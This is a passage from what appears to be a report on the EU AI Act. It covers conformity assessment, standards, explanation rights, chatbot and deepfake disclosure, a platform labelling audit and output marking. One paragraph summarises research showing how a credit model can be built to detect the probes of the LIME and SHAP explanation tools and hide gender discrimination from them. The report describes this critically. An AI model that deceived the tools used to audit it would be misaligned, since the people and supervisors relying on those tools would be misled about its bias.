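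The method makes many small random changes to an input and records how confident the model becomes in its most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be mathematically transformed to follow one, the tester can calculate how likely a random change is to cause an error. Repeating this for many inputs gives an estimate for the whole system. The tester needs no access to the model's inner workings. In an earlier study that Levy and Perl cite, the estimates came within one percentage point of exact calculations on small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions.

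That would be useful for an automatic braking system, their main case study. For the ranking tool, a similar test could estimate how often a trivial change to the layout of a CV removes someone from the shortlist. But it would not detect a tool that consistently ranks women too low, because such a tool gives stable answers. An official threshold for discrimination would therefore need a different test. The method also does not cover deliberate manipulation, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that its statistical assumption does not always hold.

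### Conformity assessment and standards

Once the file is complete, the firm carries out the conformity assessment, which for a hiring tool is "internal control" under Article 43. The firm checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation against Articles 9 to 15, and confirms that it developed the tool as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking, which can be digital for software, and registers the tool in the EU database. The marking shows others in the supply chain that the firm takes responsibility for compliance, but no authority need have tested the tool.

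| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit and exam marking | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise a notified body |
| AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as surgical robots | Usually a notified body, under the procedure in the product law |

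Harmonised standards are voluntary technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* explains that, under Article 40, a system that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. A supervisor who disagrees must show what is wrong. Without a standard, the firm has to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" means and defend its answer if challenged.

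All but one of the standards were still in development in October 2026. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* by Tristan Marcelin (2026) of the European Parliament's research service. The first standard, EN 18286, gained its legal status on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

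CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the new standard as covering the provider's quality management system in any sector. The standard can help the firm organise its testing and record-keeping, but it does not specify how much bias in a ranking is too much.

If the high-risk rules applied today, biometric systems would need an outside assessor, because their providers would have no full set of standards to follow. The hiring tool's provider would still assess itself, but with less guidance.

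### When a changed tool becomes a new one

The firm will probably retrain its tool as new applications come in. The Act requires a new conformity assessment for a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the firm described quarterly retraining in its documentation and set limits on how much the results may change, it can retrain within those limits without a new assessment. Turning the tool into one that selects employees for dismissal would require a new assessment.

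Ferrario argues that these rules depend on a philosophical judgement about when a changed system is still the same system. He holds that a system remains the same if it keeps its function and commitments, such as accuracy and fairness, and meets those commitments to the same degree. This test is stricter than the Act. Read literally, it would treat a ranking tool that became more accurate as a different system, whereas the Act addresses only unplanned changes that affect compliance or purpose.

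Ferrario finds a larger gap when two versions exist side by side. Suppose the firm sells one supermarket chain a version that favours weekend availability and another chain a version that favours experience. He argues that, for stand-alone systems like this, the Act provides no test of whether evidence about one version also covers the other. The answer could be worth a lot of money, because the transitional rules exempt further copies of a type and model that was lawfully on sale before December 2027. He recommends that providers describe the intended purpose precisely enough to test. "Ranks applicants for cashier jobs by predicted first-year performance" would give an inspector much more to check than "supports recruitment".

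### Whether providers should check themselves

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this arrangement in an influential 2021 article on the draft Act. They expected private standards bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights, to do much of the real rule-making, and most providers to check their own compliance. Levy and Perl report a related criticism of the final Act by the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who objects that the risk categories are rigid and that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny.

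The concern about standards bodies led a civil society organisation to complain. It argued that CEN and CENELEC are not required to publish the names of those who write the standards or the minutes of their meetings, according to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, closed the case on 25 November 2026. The case record published with the reply from the European Commission (2026) lists no maladministration, but the Ombudsman called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). This matters for hiring because a standard on bias would involve a choice about fairness as well as a technical specification.

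Providers may also get the law wrong in good faith. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 online tools that claim to help firms assess their own compliance. They ran six scenarios, including a CV-screening system, through eight questionnaire-based tools and analysed the 48 resulting reports. The 12 tools covered risk classification better than duties such as data governance and cybersecurity. The reports often repeated legal obligations without explaining what to do next. Tao and colleagues warn of a "false sense of compliance", especially for small firms without legal expertise.

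Defenders reply that self-assessment is normal in product safety. A toy maker that follows the harmonised standards can generally assess its own toys, and inspectors step in if something goes wrong. Recital 125 of the Act gives a further reason for limiting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", which is that professional certifiers have experience with product safety but stand-alone AI poses different risks. An assessor who has never audited a hiring model might add cost and issue a reassuring certificate without finding much. Laux and colleagues pointed out that outside assessors also depend on fees from the companies they assess.

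A provider that assesses its own system is also open to later checks. Market surveillance authorities can demand the technical documentation and training data and, if these are not enough, the source code. If the provider signed a false declaration, inspectors can use its own file against it. The authorities can also order corrections or take a system off the market.

This is a strong reply for products whose failures are easy to see. If a toy breaks and injures a child, the parents complain. An applicant ranked low by a biased hiring tool usually just receives a rejection, and nobody can see the bias without comparing many applicants. Inspectors would therefore have to look for it, which takes staff and expertise, and member states were late in setting up their supervisory arrangements. Until national authorities carry out inspections, the critics have the better argument on hiring tools.

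Under Article 43 of the Act, the Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other Annex III uses without new legislation, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

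## What people can learn about decisions made with high-risk AI

Providers write the technical documentation for the authorities, so an applicant rejected by a high-risk system never sees it. The Act gives others less detailed information. The organisation using the system receives instructions, workers and applicants receive a notice, and the public can consult a database. Someone who thinks a decision has harmed their rights can also ask for an explanation.

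### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Suppose a bank uses software to score loan applicants. If the software adds up points for ten facts, such as income and missed payments, a loan officer can follow the whole calculation, which makes the model interpretable. If the software is a neural network with thousands of inputs, nobody can follow the calculation, but a second program can estimate which inputs mattered most for one applicant. This estimate is called an explanation, and it can be wrong. Transparency is the broadest term and covers any information about the system that reaches people, including the fact that the bank uses one.

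In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) draw similar distinctions and object that the Act uses the three words interchangeably. Article 3 defines none of them. Recital 27 describes transparency as a mixture of traceability, explainability, and telling people that they are dealing with AI and what their rights are.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret" its output, but this loose wording leaves open what deployers must be able to learn in practice. A loan officer could interpret a score of 540 by knowing that one in eight people with that score fails to repay, or by knowing why this applicant scored 540. A good manual is enough for the first, but the second needs either an interpretable model or a reliable way to explain an opaque one, and Article 13 does not clearly require either.

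### What deployers receive

Every provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, the human oversight measures, any changes the provider has planned in advance, and how to collect and read the logs. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system cannot explain its output can apparently leave this out.

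This weakens the later duties, because the bank has to answer the applicant but may know only what the provider has told it. The 2026 amendment postponed the duty in Article 13, along with the other high-risk requirements, without changing the article's wording.

### What workers and applicants are told

*Article 26*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires deployers to notify people in two cases. An employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. Any deployer that uses an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must inform those people. For example, a supermarket chain that ranks job applicants with AI has to tell the applicants. If it also uses AI to evaluate its cashiers, it has to tell the cashiers and their representatives before it starts.

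Article 26 requires deployers to tell people only that they are subject to the system, so the notice can be very short. Under Recital 93, which is not binding, deployers should also state the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. For decisions about people outside the workplace, the Act does not specify when deployers must give the notice, so a bank might place it deep in an application form. The separate EU directive on data protection in law enforcement governs notice of police use and allows authorities to withhold information in some circumstances.

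Even a one-line notice is useful, because people who do not know that a bank used AI have no reason to ask what part the AI played. The amendment delayed these duties but did not otherwise change them. It also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, and these could give more detail on when and how to notify people.

### What the public can look up

Article 71 requires the Commission to run an EU database of high-risk systems, most of it open to the public. *Article 49* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of Annex III systems to register themselves and the system before sale or first use. Public authorities must also register their use of such a system. Private deployers don't have to, so the database may show that a credit-scoring product exists without showing which banks use it.

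An entry for a high-risk system in the EU database includes its purpose, a brief description of its inputs and operating logic, and usually the instructions for use. A consumer group could therefore read what a provider tells banks about a product's accuracy. The two main exceptions are systems for critical infrastructure, which go into national registers, and systems for law enforcement, migration and border control, which go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Entries in this closed section leave out the operating logic.

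The database also covers systems that providers have themselves exempted from the high-risk category, but the 2026 amendment shortened these entries. Providers must still name the condition they rely on, such as "narrow procedural task", but they no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. The recitals to the amending regulation describe the change as more proportionate and note that the authorities can still request the full assessment. Journalists and researchers cannot request it, so they will find it harder to spot a provider that has wrongly exempted itself.

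### The right to ask for an explanation

Article 86 is the only one of these duties that concerns a particular decision. As the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out, a person can use it when three conditions hold:

- A deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree.
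- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It does not have to explain how the model calculated its output. EU or national law may create exceptions, and Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right.

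BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, points out that Article 86 sets no deadline and does not require a deployer that thinks it owes no explanation to say why. BEUC wants guidelines that require deployers to give reasons for a refusal within a short period and encourage them to explain significant decisions without being asked. The amended Act does not specifically list Article 86 among the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines.

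It is also unclear when the right becomes useful. The amendment postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 and the registration rules are outside those sections, so on a literal reading they have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies credit-scoring systems as high-risk is in the postponed part, so these provisions probably have little to apply to before December 2027.

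The right to an explanation under Article 86 may take longer to apply to older systems, because the exemption for systems already on the market covers deployers as well as providers. A bank that keeps using a scoring system first sold in 2026 may therefore not have to explain its decisions under that article until the system's design changes significantly.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a €9,000 car loan in 2028. The bank uses a newly released credit-scoring system and refuses her. What she can demand depends largely on how much a person contributed to the decision.

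If the software automatically refuses everyone below a certain score, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives her the stronger rights. Article 22 covers decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing. She can state her view, contest the refusal and ask for a human to review it. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

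The leading judgment on that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her, by automated assessment, as not creditworthy enough. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrets protected the rest. The information it gave her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

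The Court of Justice held that the woman the agency had scored had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. The complexity of the system does not excuse a company from explaining it. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna had thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the values the agency had assigned to her, and a list of other scores calculated in the same way over a year. A formula alone would not meet the Court of Justice's standard, nor would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.

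The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how much a change in the data would have affected the result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. For example, the bank might tell the car buyer that it would have approved the loan if she had earned €300 more a month.

The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold an explanation. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court held that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

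A bank cannot easily avoid the GDPR by buying its credit scores from another company. In an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

If a loan officer instead reads the file, weighs the score alongside other factors and refuses the loan, Article 22 of the GDPR probably does not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act still applies, because it covers decisions that people make with the help of AI.

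| | GDPR | Article 86 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Solely automated decisions, including scores on which a lender draws strongly | Decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes them |
| Who must explain | The bank, or the credit agency for its own score | The bank |
| What she can learn | Which of her data counted and how they led to the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
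| What she can do next | Ask for human review and contest the decision | Complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85; no right to a new decision |
| Trade secrets | An authority or court weighs them case by case | No specific rule in Article 86 |

A third law, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, also matters for this loan. It lets consumers demand an explanation and a human review whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if a person makes the final decision. The national laws implementing it were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide an equivalent right, so it may add little for ordinary consumer loans.

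This supports an article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, which argues that Article 86 may add little in practice to the GDPR. But the new right is more clearly useful in hiring, where a recruiter often makes the final choice after seeing a machine's ranking and there is no equivalent of the credit directive.

### Whether an explanation helps people contest a decision

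The Court treats explanation as a means of contesting decisions, since people cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for them. This reasoning is plausible when the problem is a factual error. If the bank tells the car buyer that two missed payments lowered her score, but it was someone else with the same name who missed them, she knows what to challenge.

An explanation helps much less when her data are correct but the model is unfair. If her postcode lowered her score, she would need the results for many applicants, not just an explanation of her own case, to find out whether the model uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity. Counterfactuals are also limited because several can be true at once. If three more years at her current address would also have secured the loan, but the bank mentions only her income, she won't learn that the model penalises people who move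 house.

The Austrian case also shows how slowly such rights can work. A court found in October 2019 that the agency had failed to explain itself properly, and that decision became final. More than five years later, the customer was still trying to enforce it. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, notes that the national court still had to resolve the dispute itself.

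Experiments give further reasons for caution. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 participants estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see how the model worked, while others saw only its inputs and prediction. People who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

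In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested AI explanations on three tasks. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews in two and answered law-school admission questions in the third. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Its advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

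Explanations do not always have this effect. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 731 participants who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. An explanation of a credit score might therefore help a loan officer if it pointed to a document in the file, but a list of 20 weighted factors might only make the score look more scientific.

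All three studies put people in roughly the loan officer's position and gave them advice they could accept or reject. A refused applicant has a stronger motive than the officer to look for mistakes, so she may be less inclined to defer to the system. She also has less information and expertise. The experiments are therefore better evidence about human oversight than about whether applicants can win a challenge.

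The explanation may also be misleading. Teodorescu and colleagues warn of "fairwashing", in which an explanation tool makes a biased model look fair. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how someone could do this deliberately. LIME and SHAP are explanation tools that feed a model many altered versions of a person's data and measure how its output changes. These artificial records often look unlike those of real people, so a model can be trained to recognise them. The team used German credit data to build a model that discriminated by gender on realistic records but not on artificial ones. The tools could then attribute its decisions to an unrelated factor, and a bank could pass on that explanation in good faith.

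### Auditors, courts and journalists

Defenders of disclosure can reply that it serves others besides applicants. Courts may use it, or object to its absence. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 Dutch ruling against SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. The court found that the system violated human rights, partly because it was not transparent. BEUC adds that a good explanation can support a complaint to a market surveillance authority, which can investigate in ways the complainant cannot.

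Journalists can also find patterns that no individual would see. In 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* analysed a model that Rotterdam had used to rank welfare recipients for fraud investigations. They ran the model on different profiles and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's risk score.

This reply is persuasive, but it holds only if enough information is disclosed. The Rotterdam investigation was possible because the journalists obtained the model and its training data, neither of which the EU database will contain. The database's public entries could help reporters decide where to look, and they will show which public authorities use a system.

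Article 77 gives better access to equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights. They can request the documentation that the Act requires when they need it for their work. Since the 2026 amendment, they send these requests to the market surveillance authority, which must hand over the documents without undue delay, getting them from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the car buyer suspected discrimination, an equality body could obtain the provider's bias tests this way.

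## Telling people about chatbots, deepfakes and AI-written text

The duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026 and are not limited to high-risk systems. Under Article 50(1), providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with AI. Under Articles 50(3) and 50(4), deployers must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data, and must label deepfakes and some AI-written text. Article 50(2) also requires marks meant for software to read. The disclosures let people take the AI's involvement into account when they decide how far to trust what they see or hear, but they don't explain how the AI works.

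The Act's wording leaves many cases open, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) settle a good number of them through examples. The Commission approved the text on 20 July 2026, with formal adoption to follow once the translations were ready, and has since published it in the EU's other languages. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

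### When a chatbot must identify itself

Article 50(1) covers AI systems that providers intend to interact directly with people. Interaction means a two-way exchange, so a customer-service chatbot counts, but a spam filter or a video recommender does not. The exchange must also be direct, so if an employee uses AI to draft a reply to a customer, then properly checks it and sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee. But a company cannot avoid the duty just because an employee could in theory step in and correct its chatbot.

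An AI agent that writes emails for someone has to disclose itself only if it deals with the recipient directly. Suppose a woman asks an agent to arrange a visit from a plumber. If the agent drafts the email and she reads it and sends it herself, the plumber is corresponding with her, and nobody has to disclose anything. If the agent sends the email and negotiates the time, the plumber must be told that it is an AI acting for her. The provider often cannot know in advance whether a person or another machine will answer, so the European Commission expects agents to disclose themselves wherever they are reasonably likely to interact with a person.

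Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with AI. The Commission added the part about naming whoever an AI agent is acting for. The reason is accountability, since a plumber booked by an agent needs to know who will pay if the agent books the wrong day.

Providers do not have to disclose AI that is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard borrowed from consumer law. The Commission accepts this exception only where "almost no doubt" remains. The provider must work out who is likely to interact with the system and what an average member of that audience would realise. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, because they have no reason to expect a human. A computer-controlled character in a single-player game can also qualify. A help-desk chatbot on a public website does not, because people who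 know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one.

The Commission requires disclosure for a robotic companion pet if it closely resembles a real animal and imitates the way pets behave with people, even though most people know that a robot dog is a robot. Visible mechanical parts would make it more obvious that the pet is artificial. The likely audience also matters, because children and people with dementia may be less sure that it isn't a real animal.

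More generally, the Commission says providers cannot rely on the exception if a system is open to the public and its users include vulnerable people who are less likely to realise that it is AI. This is hard to reconcile with a test based on the average person, because almost any public audience includes some children and elderly people. In practice the exception covers only professional tools and a few simple products, such as home appliances with narrow functions. The Commission justifies this by saying that people find it increasingly hard to tell AI from humans. But people who see the same notice everywhere stop noticing it, which the guidelines themselves call "banner blindness".

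A separate exception covers AI that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes. For example, an undercover chatbot that talks to suspected fraudsters would not work if it had to disclose that it was AI. The exception does not cover chatbots that the public uses to report crimes. The authorising law must set out purposes and safeguards, but it need not name the system, so the public may never learn that the police use it.

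### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Article 50(3) covers two kinds of system that people may not notice. Emotion recognition systems infer feelings or intentions from biometric data, such as faces or voices. Biometric categorisation systems use such data to group people, for instance by age or gender. A museum that estimates visitors' ages from camera images could put a notice at every entrance to the room. A game that infers players' emotions through a webcam could show a message before it starts. The duty to inform people also applies when the deployer analyses recordings later.

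The notice need only state that the system is operating. Data-protection law governs what else the museum must tell its visitors and whether it may process their images. A notice does not make a banned use lawful, so putting up a sign does not entitle an employer to read its workers' emotions.

The police exception is broader here than for chatbots. The law must permit the use, but it does not have to expressly authorise the police to keep it from the people concerned. Even when people are told, notice protects them only weakly in some places. A museum visitor who sees a sign can avoid that room, but a commuter who sees the same sign at a railway station may have no other way to get to work.

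### What counts as a deepfake

The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio recording or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to ...". Content can meet this definition even if its maker did not intend to deceive anyone.

The word "existing" causes the most difficulty. On a strict reading, a fake video of a real minister would be a deepfake, but a fake video of an invented eyewitness to an invented flood would not, although it could mislead just as many people. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports that legal scholars had not agreed on the scope of the definition. The Commission chose the broad reading, under which the subject need only be something that could plausibly exist or have existed. This fits the aim of preventing deception, but it stretches the ordinary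 meaning of "existing", and a court could narrow it.

The last part of the definition depends on the audience. Deployers have to consider everyone who can reasonably be expected to see the content, rather than an average viewer. If it would fool only the children or the less digitally experienced people among them, that may be enough. These examples from the guidelines show how the definition works:

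| Content | Deepfake? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower | No | It could not exist |
| A realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff | Yes | Staff could think the executive recorded the message |
| An advertisement that makes a product look better than it is | Yes | It misleads buyers about the product |
| A real car against an AI-generated background | No, unless the advertisement misleads people about the car | The background barely affects what buyers believe about the car |
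| A film with real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie | No | Film audiences expect artificial scenery |
| A film with a digitally de-aged actor | Yes, with a lighter duty | AI has altered an essential part of the performance, but the film is evidently fiction |

The film with the de-aged actor falls under a special rule for works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The studio must still disclose the deepfake, but it may do so without spoiling the film, for example by showing a notice at the beginning instead of an icon in every scene. A documentary that de-aged a politician would usually need the ordinary label, because when a work mixes information with art, the Commission gives priority to the informative side.

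The special rule protects freedom of expression and of the arts, but it works less well when people share clips elsewhere. A fake speech by a minister is evidently satire on a comedy programme's own channel, whereas someone who sees 20 seconds of it on another site may get neither the context nor the opening notice. The programme's makers must plan for the audience they can reasonably foresee, but not for everyone who might later copy the clip.

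A label also does not make an unlawful deepfake lawful. For example, the Act's ban on non-consensual sexual deepfakes applies even if they are labelled.

### When AI-written text needs a label

The rule for text is much narrower and covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. A fantasy novel therefore needs no label, but an AI-written storm warning on a weather service's social media page does, unless a person has reviewed it.

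One of the Commission's examples is a newspaper website that carries an AI-generated summary of a journalist's article about a town council decision. The summary needs a label even though a human wrote the article, because AI produced the text that readers see. If a reader asks a chatbot to summarise the same article, the answer needs no label under this rule, since only that reader can see it.

The newspaper can drop the label if an editor reviews the summary and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The editor must examine the substance and check the facts. Correcting the spelling or having a second AI system check the first is not enough. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies. The newspaper should also make it easy to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

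This exception makes sense if the main danger of AI-written news is that nobody has checked it. An editor who verifies the summary and takes responsibility for its mistakes gives readers the same protection they have with any other article. The exception also spares newspapers from labelling every text on which a journalist used AI.

But some readers will want to know that a machine wrote the text, even if an editor has reviewed it. An editor who has to approve 200 summaries a day will be tempted to skim them, and readers can't tell a skimmed summary from a verified one. Supervisors can ask for evidence of the review, but readers have to trust that unlabelled text was checked properly. The Act is stricter with pictures. If the same newspaper illustrates its report with a realistic AI-generated image of the council meeting, it must label the image, however carefully an editor has checked it.

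### What a proper disclosure looks like

Article 50(5) requires all these disclosures to be "clear and distinguishable", to reach people no later than their first interaction or exposure, and to meet any accessibility rules that apply. A chatbot could open with "You are interacting with an AI system". The Commission rejects disclosures that appear only in the terms and conditions, a bare reference to an "assistant", and a general statement that a website uses AI. "This system uses LLMs" is not enough either, because it names a technology without telling users that they are interacting with an AI system.

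One notice at the start is usually enough for a chatbot. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, conversations with children, or AI companions that people may become attached to. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks. A label at the start of a video is not enough if viewers are likely to join midway.

Deployers can label content with a free EU icon, which the Commission published in June 2026 with its voluntary Transparency Code. The icon has three versions, according to Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content*. One reads "AI GENERATED", for fully synthetic content, another reads "AI MODIFIED", for content that AI has partly changed, and the third reads just "AI". CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that people in user tests recognised this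 basic version better when a text label accompanied it. Using the icon is voluntary and does not prove compliance. A tiny icon in a corner could be too hard to notice.

### Private users and platforms

The duty to label deepfakes falls on deployers, so it does not cover people who use AI privately. The European Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, applies this exemption even to people who share their deepfakes on social media. A retired teacher who posts a realistic fake video of a minister taking a bribe therefore has no duty under the Act to label it. But an influencer who regularly earns money from such videos must label them, as must a political party whose volunteers make them on its behalf.

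The exception keeps a law about products and professional conduct out of private life. Few people would want a market inspector to check deepfakes shared within a family. But the exception also covers public posts, and a fake bribery video does the same damage whether or not its maker earns money from it. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the exception could apply to a large share of social media users. A narrower exception could have covered only content shared with family and friends.

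Platforms that only carry other people's content are not deployers either, because they did not decide to use the AI. A platform has duties if it offers its own image generator or makes its own advertisements with AI. Otherwise, the Commission only encourages platforms to preserve labels and help users detect AI content.

This division of labour seems fair, because a platform often cannot tell how someone made a video. But it leaves out the companies best placed to show a label to millions of viewers. The Digital Services Act partly fills this gap by requiring platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce risks to things like elections and public health. One measure it lists is prominently labelling deceptive images, audio and video, including fakes made with ordinary editing software or any other technology, but platforms may choose other measures.

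People who set out to deceive the public can also ignore the duty. Kovalchuk (2026) argues in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that the rules can improve transparency and accountability but cannot by themselves deal with the broader threats to European democracies, including foreign interference. A foreign intelligence service that spreads a fake speech in the EU may well legally be a deployer, but it is unlikely to label the speech or pay a fine.

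### What platforms label in practice

Rijsbosch and colleagues, from Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen, tested how Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube label AI content. At the end of August 2026 they used new accounts to collect 10,722 public posts. Fifteen of their search terms were about subjects such as war, floods and elections, and five were about AI. They examined 500 of the posts by hand, 125 from each platform, using the Commission's definition of a deepfake.

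They found 75 deepfakes. Of these, 43 were among the 400 posts from searches on war, elections and similar subjects. Only 14 of those 43 (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels. Across all the searches, deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views. Some of the AI content was alarming, including fabricated war footage and fake segments hidden inside longer compilations.

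On 21 September they ran a second test, uploading 17 realistic images and videos they had made with ten popular AI tools. The platforms automatically labelled 36 of the 59 resulting posts (61%), although 15 of the 17 files contained detectable signs of their AI origin.

| Platform | What creators must label | Test uploads labelled | Share of AI labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|---|
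| Instagram | Photorealistic video and realistic audio, but not images | 14 of 17 | 60% |
| TikTok | Realistic-looking scenes or people | 10 of 17 | 100% |
| X | No explicit requirement | 7 of 17 | 100% |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | 5 of 8 | 82% |

The figures in the last column come from the larger collection of posts. Instagram labelled the most uploads, but many of its labels appeared only in the post's description. Opening the description takes one or two clicks, so these labels do little to inform people who scroll past.

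These results are probably an improvement. In an earlier 2026 test by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, Instagram labelled only 14% of uploads and TikTok about a third. The two tests used different AI tools, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The 33% figure is also less precise than it looks. It is based on 43 posts found through particular search terms, so it is not an estimate for whole platforms. The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only when they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. They often found it hard to decide what was a deepfake, even when using the guidelines.

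An unlabelled deepfake in the sample also doesn't necessarily break the law. Some of the posts dated from before August 2026, when nobody had to label them, and many of the people who posted them may have been private users, who are exempt. Fabricated war footage can mislead viewers even if its maker was exempt, but the audit is better evidence of how much the Act leaves out than of how many people disobey it.

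The definition of a deepfake also leaves out some harmful content. Rijsbosch and colleagues found stylised AI depictions of politicians that looked too artificial to meet it but could still cause harm. They also found that the platforms' labels differ in wording, placement and meaning, and they suggest that guidance under the Digital Services Act recommend the EU icons to all platforms.

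## Marking AI output so that machines can detect it

A platform can label an AI-generated video automatically only if its software recognises the video as AI-generated. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that it is detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. This duty covers much more content than the duty to add visible labels, which requires deployers to label only deepfakes and some published text. Providers also have to mark output such as a cartoon dragon or a long birthday poem.

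### What Article 50(2) requires

Providers' technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". A robust mark survives ordinary handling of the content, and an interoperable one can be used without the provider's own software. The Act sets no minimum detection rate. Providers may take into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the Act may allow weaker marks for text than for images.

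The duty to mark AI output falls on the provider of the finished system. If a start-up builds a greeting-card app on another company's image model, the start-up must make sure that the cards carry a mark.

Article 50(2) exempts AI that assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied, so a program that corrects the spelling in a letter does not have to mark its output. The crime-fighting exception for chatbots applies here too. The Commission's guidelines also exempt source code, output meant only for other machines, and some output that stays within an industrial process.

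New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026. Systems already on sale had a grace period that ended on 2 December, as Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

### Signed metadata and image watermarks

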